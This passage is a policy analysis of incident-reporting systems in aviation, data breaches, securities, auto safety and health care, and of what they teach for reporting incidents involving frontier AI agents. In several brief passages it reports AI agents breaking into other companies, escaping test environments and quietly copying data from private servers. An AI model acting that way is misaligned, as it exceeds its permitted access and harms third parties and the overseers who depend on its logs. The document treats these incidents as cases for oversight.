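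The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It soon decided that more people would take part if a different agency received the reports and removed the names. NASA has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

The voluntary system supplements a mandatory one. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) require an aircraft's operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, of any accident and certain serious incidents. These incidents include in-flight fires, flight control failures, mid-air collisions and airliners landing on the wrong runway, and operators must report them even if nobody was hurt. For most of these incidents, operators don't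 have to judge how close the flight came to disaster, so two airlines with the same incident will usually both know they have to report it.

| | Mandatory notice to the NTSB | Voluntary report to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The aircraft's operator | Anyone, but mostly pilots |
| What they report | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Any hazard or unsafe event, except accidents and crimes |
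| Deadline | Immediately, with a written report within 10 days of an accident | None, but 10 days to qualify for relief from penalties |
| Identity of the reporter | Known to investigators | Removed |
| Can the recipient punish anyone? | No | No |

At NASA, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They can call the reporter, and they alert the responsible organization if a hazard looks urgent. NASA then sends back the part of the form that identifies the reporter, keeps no copy of it, and destroys the original report after the analysis. Many of the analysts are retired pilots and air traffic controllers, and NASA doesn't let analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

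The returned slip of paper is valuable because it proves that the person filed a report. As FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains, the agency may not use the report itself to take action against anyone, but it may learn about a violation in some other way, for example from an air traffic controller. It can then put the violation on record, but it will not fine the person or suspend their license if:

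- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

The words "should have known" prevent a pilot from gaining time to report by not checking what happened. SB 53 has no such wording. NASA also excludes accidents and crimes from confidentiality and forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached, so nobody can escape responsibility for a crash by reporting it confidentially. A safe harbor for AI developers could copy both features.

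ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, an average of 8,841 a month, and by April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though the figure it gives for February 2026 is 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of February's reports. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

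These numbers show that people are willing to report, but they don't measure how many accidents ASRS has prevented, which NASA says cannot be known. Its documented successes are often modest, such as getting an airport to repaint a confusing marking or the FAA to correct a chart. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how dangerous each flight is, because it varies with the number of flights. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

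ASRS mostly avoids the first-mover problem rather than solving it, because a pilot who reports is protected from a penalty whether or not any other pilot reports. In the five-developer example, a developer gains nothing from its own report. The pilot's airline also loses little, because NASA removes information that could identify the airline.

Having a trusted, neutral recipient was not enough to bring most US railroads into a voluntary incident reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviews incident reporting in nine industries, describes the confidential system, which was modeled on ASRS and is also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined by 2022, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. The count gives a small local line the same weight as a national one, so it doesn't show how much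 rail traffic the system covered.

### What breach notification laws changed

A data breach resembles an AI incident more closely than a plane crash does, because the victims often can't see it. Before the 2000s, a company that lost its customers' personal information could usually keep quiet. In 2003, California began requiring companies to notify the people affected. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such laws, and by 2018 all 50 did.

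*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) is the best-known study of these laws. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that didn't yet. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009. An earlier version put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

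The data came from victims' complaints to the FTC, which covered identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets, so the estimated 6.1% fall looks surprisingly large. If breaches caused 35% of identity theft, the highest share the paper mentions, the laws would have to have prevented about 17% of breach-related thefts to produce that fall. Complaints are also an imperfect measure because a new law might make people more likely to notice and report identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues tried to adjust for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft, and their result held up.

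It isn't clear how the laws would have produced such an effect. People who receive a notice can protect themselves by freezing their credit or closing accounts, but many don't. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to send notices. Laws that the researchers classed as stricter, because they covered more organizations and breaches and let victims sue, did no better than the others.

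Breach notification laws should make more breaches public, and the number of reported breaches did rise as the laws spread, so it is hard to tell whether security improved. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws. But the number on record would also stay the same if the laws halved the true number of breaches and doubled the share that companies disclosed. A rise in reports to California in 2027 could likewise mean more incidents or more complete reporting.

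Who receives the notice may matter more than whether there is one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites Kesari (2024), which found that requiring companies to notify the state attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Kesari compared states that adopted particular rules with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends beforehand. A plausible reason for the reduction is that an attorney general can investigate and sue, while most customers can only complain. However, other estimates find no lasting reduction in identity theft, even in states with this requirement.

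Kesari also found a loophole. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, reasonably assuming that thieves couldn't read it, so companies didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints. The exemption for evaluations in the state AI laws could become a similar loophole.

### How much disclosure costs a firm

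Being singled out can hurt a firm partly because customers can leave for a rival. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers left Home Depot, a home improvement chain, after a data breach. Hackers stole 56 million of its customers' card numbers over several months in 2014, and the company apparently didn't know until a journalist revealed the breach that September.

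The researchers had 20 weeks of debit card sales from 302 Home Depot stores. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that didn't. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more where it was easy to shop elsewhere, but the researchers found no such difference.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The margin of error on sales is wide enough that stores near a Lowe's could have lost around 15% relative to the others. The results for customer visits are more precise and make a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. The study covers only one retailer, whose customers could feel fairly safe again once their banks had replaced their cards. A bank that uses an AI agent has more reason to leave the agent's developer after hearing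 that the agent broke into another company, because the next version might do it again.

Even so, the study suggests that developers may overestimate how many customers they would lose by reporting. By 2014, breach notices were common and nearly every state required them, so sending one did not make Home Depot look unusually careless. That fits the idea that a mandate makes each report less damaging, though the study can't show that customers would have reacted more strongly before the laws passed.

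Hydari and colleagues point out that breach disclosure laws are supposed to improve security by making companies afraid of losing revenue. If customers stay after a company discloses a breach, it has little reason to prevent the next one. A law that lets AI developers report incidents without losing much revenue will therefore need some other source of pressure, such as a regulator that checks whether they have fixed the fault.

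Investors seem to react a little more than shoppers, but not for long. Romanosky and colleagues cite 2006 research which found that a company's share price fell about 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, then recovered. They also mention the retailer TJ Maxx, which put the cost of a breach disclosed in 2007 at $178 million and reported quarterly profits 47% higher a year later. Profits might have risen further without the breach, but it didn't ruin the company. A temporary fall in share price would matter more to a developer about to sell shares, as Anthropic was planning to do in October 2026.

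A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company makes that decision itself, so it can postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide, although the rule prohibits unreasonable delay. A reporting deadline for AI developers would have the same weakness if it started when a developer's lawyers concluded that an incident was reportable.

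Materiality is also the wrong test for AI incidents. If an agent copied a few hundred rows of another firm's data, the loss would be trivial for a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, even if the incident showed that the agent could escape its test environment. The SEC's rule also covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so it would usually exclude an attack by the company's agent on someone else.

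### When better monitoring looks like worse safety

In 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only if the driver complains or the police call. A manufacturer that collects more data will therefore report more crashes, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

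Suppose two manufacturers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes. One manufacturer learns about 90 of them and the other about 20. Both obey the order, but a reader of the reports would think the first manufacturer's cars crashed four and a half times as often. Dividing the reported crashes by the distance driven wouldn't help, because the second manufacturer still wouldn't know about 80 of its crashes.

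AI developers have the same problem. Anthropic found its three breaches only because it searched its logs. If customers and politicians compare developers by the number of incidents they report, its rivals will learn not to search. A mandate can't fix this by itself, since developers could comply without searching. A regulator that publishes incident counts should also publish how many runs each developer searched and how it searched them.

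In health care, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, but the doctors and nurses who know about an incident may not tell the hospital. In a survey cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a lawsuit. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, but the review also finds that fear of being identified discourages people from reporting even when a system is anonymous.

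Staff reports can miss incidents for other reasons too. In an emergency room study that the review describes, health care workers identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers helped identify others. Reports can also come mostly from one source. According to one estimate, device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US database for problems with medical products, because the law requires them to. The mandate evidently produces a lot of information, but that figure doesn't show how many malfunctions manufacturers never hear about.

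Claims that there is a fixed number of near misses for every accident call for similar caution. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. But staff probably report a patient's death more reliably than a wrong dose caught in time, so the true share of harmless incidents could be even higher. The share could also be quite different for AI agents, so a legislature shouldn't use a hospital's ratio to predict how many near misses developers will report.

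Companies sometimes avoid reporting by disputing what they have to report. NHTSA's requirements were vague when it asked car manufacturers for documents about safety defects. Some manufacturers denied that there was a defect, gave confusing answers or said the problem had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the fault NHTSA had identified.

### Which lessons apply to frontier AI

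Removing the sender's name from a report offers much less protection in frontier AI than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers. A report about a near miss over Chicago could have come from any of thousands of pilots. Limits on how officials can use a report, however, work equally well in a small industry. The FAA's promise not to punish a pilot on the basis of their report would still give the pilot some protection if everyone knew who they were.

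Voluntary schemes are also fragile in a small industry, though in a different way than among railroads. Persuading six developers to join is easier than persuading 800 railroads, but if one of the six refuses, the others lose a large share of the information. This strengthens the case for requiring companies to report serious incidents and leaving less serious ones to a voluntary system.

AI laboratories could also copy ASRS more directly by letting individual engineers report to a neutral agency. The incentive would have to be different, because pilots report partly to protect their licenses, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers are more likely to worry about being fired or sued for revealing confidential information, so they would need protection from their employers instead of from a regulator.

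AI systems change much faster than aircraft. The mountain near Dulles was still a hazard six weeks after the United crew nearly hit it, and a wrong chart stays wrong until somebody corrects it. But a strange behavior in one AI model may disappear in the next before a yearly summary describes it, so NASA's practice of screening every report within five working days would suit AI better than California's yearly schedule. Faults in test environments can last longer than faults in models, as Irregular's open internet connection did, so reports about test environments would stay useful longer.

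Aviation's list of reportable events is especially attractive for AI because people will often disagree about why an agent did something. An airline must report an in-flight fire even if nobody yet knows what started it. It must also preserve the wreckage and all its records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them, so the company can't decide which evidence matters. Unlike airlines, AI developers can save the model and run it again in the same situation hundreds of times, which may settle some arguments that evidence from a single crash could not.

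The NTSB also lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations, and companies often cooperate because they want to see the evidence. A body that investigates AI incidents could offer rival developers the same access in return for their own reports, while still sharing urgent warnings with everyone.

The hardest difference to overcome is that victims of an AI incident may never notice it. Researchers estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife end up in the FAA's records. Such a collision often leaves visible damage, and a pilot, a mechanic and an air traffic controller may each report it. If an AI agent copies a file from a private server, the only sign may be in the developer's logs.

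When people notice harm from a product, they usually don't tell the government. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem went to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a public authority. Someone harmed by an AI agent will probably complain to the company running it, which is another reason to require those companies to report serious incidents to the model's developer.

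The evidence that notifying an attorney general works better than notifying customers probably applies only in part to AI incidents. The threat of an attorney general's investigation can push companies to report data breaches because stolen data tends to turn up eventually, when criminals use or sell it. A quiet intrusion by an AI agent may never come to light, so the threat will have less effect unless someone outside the developer can search its logs.
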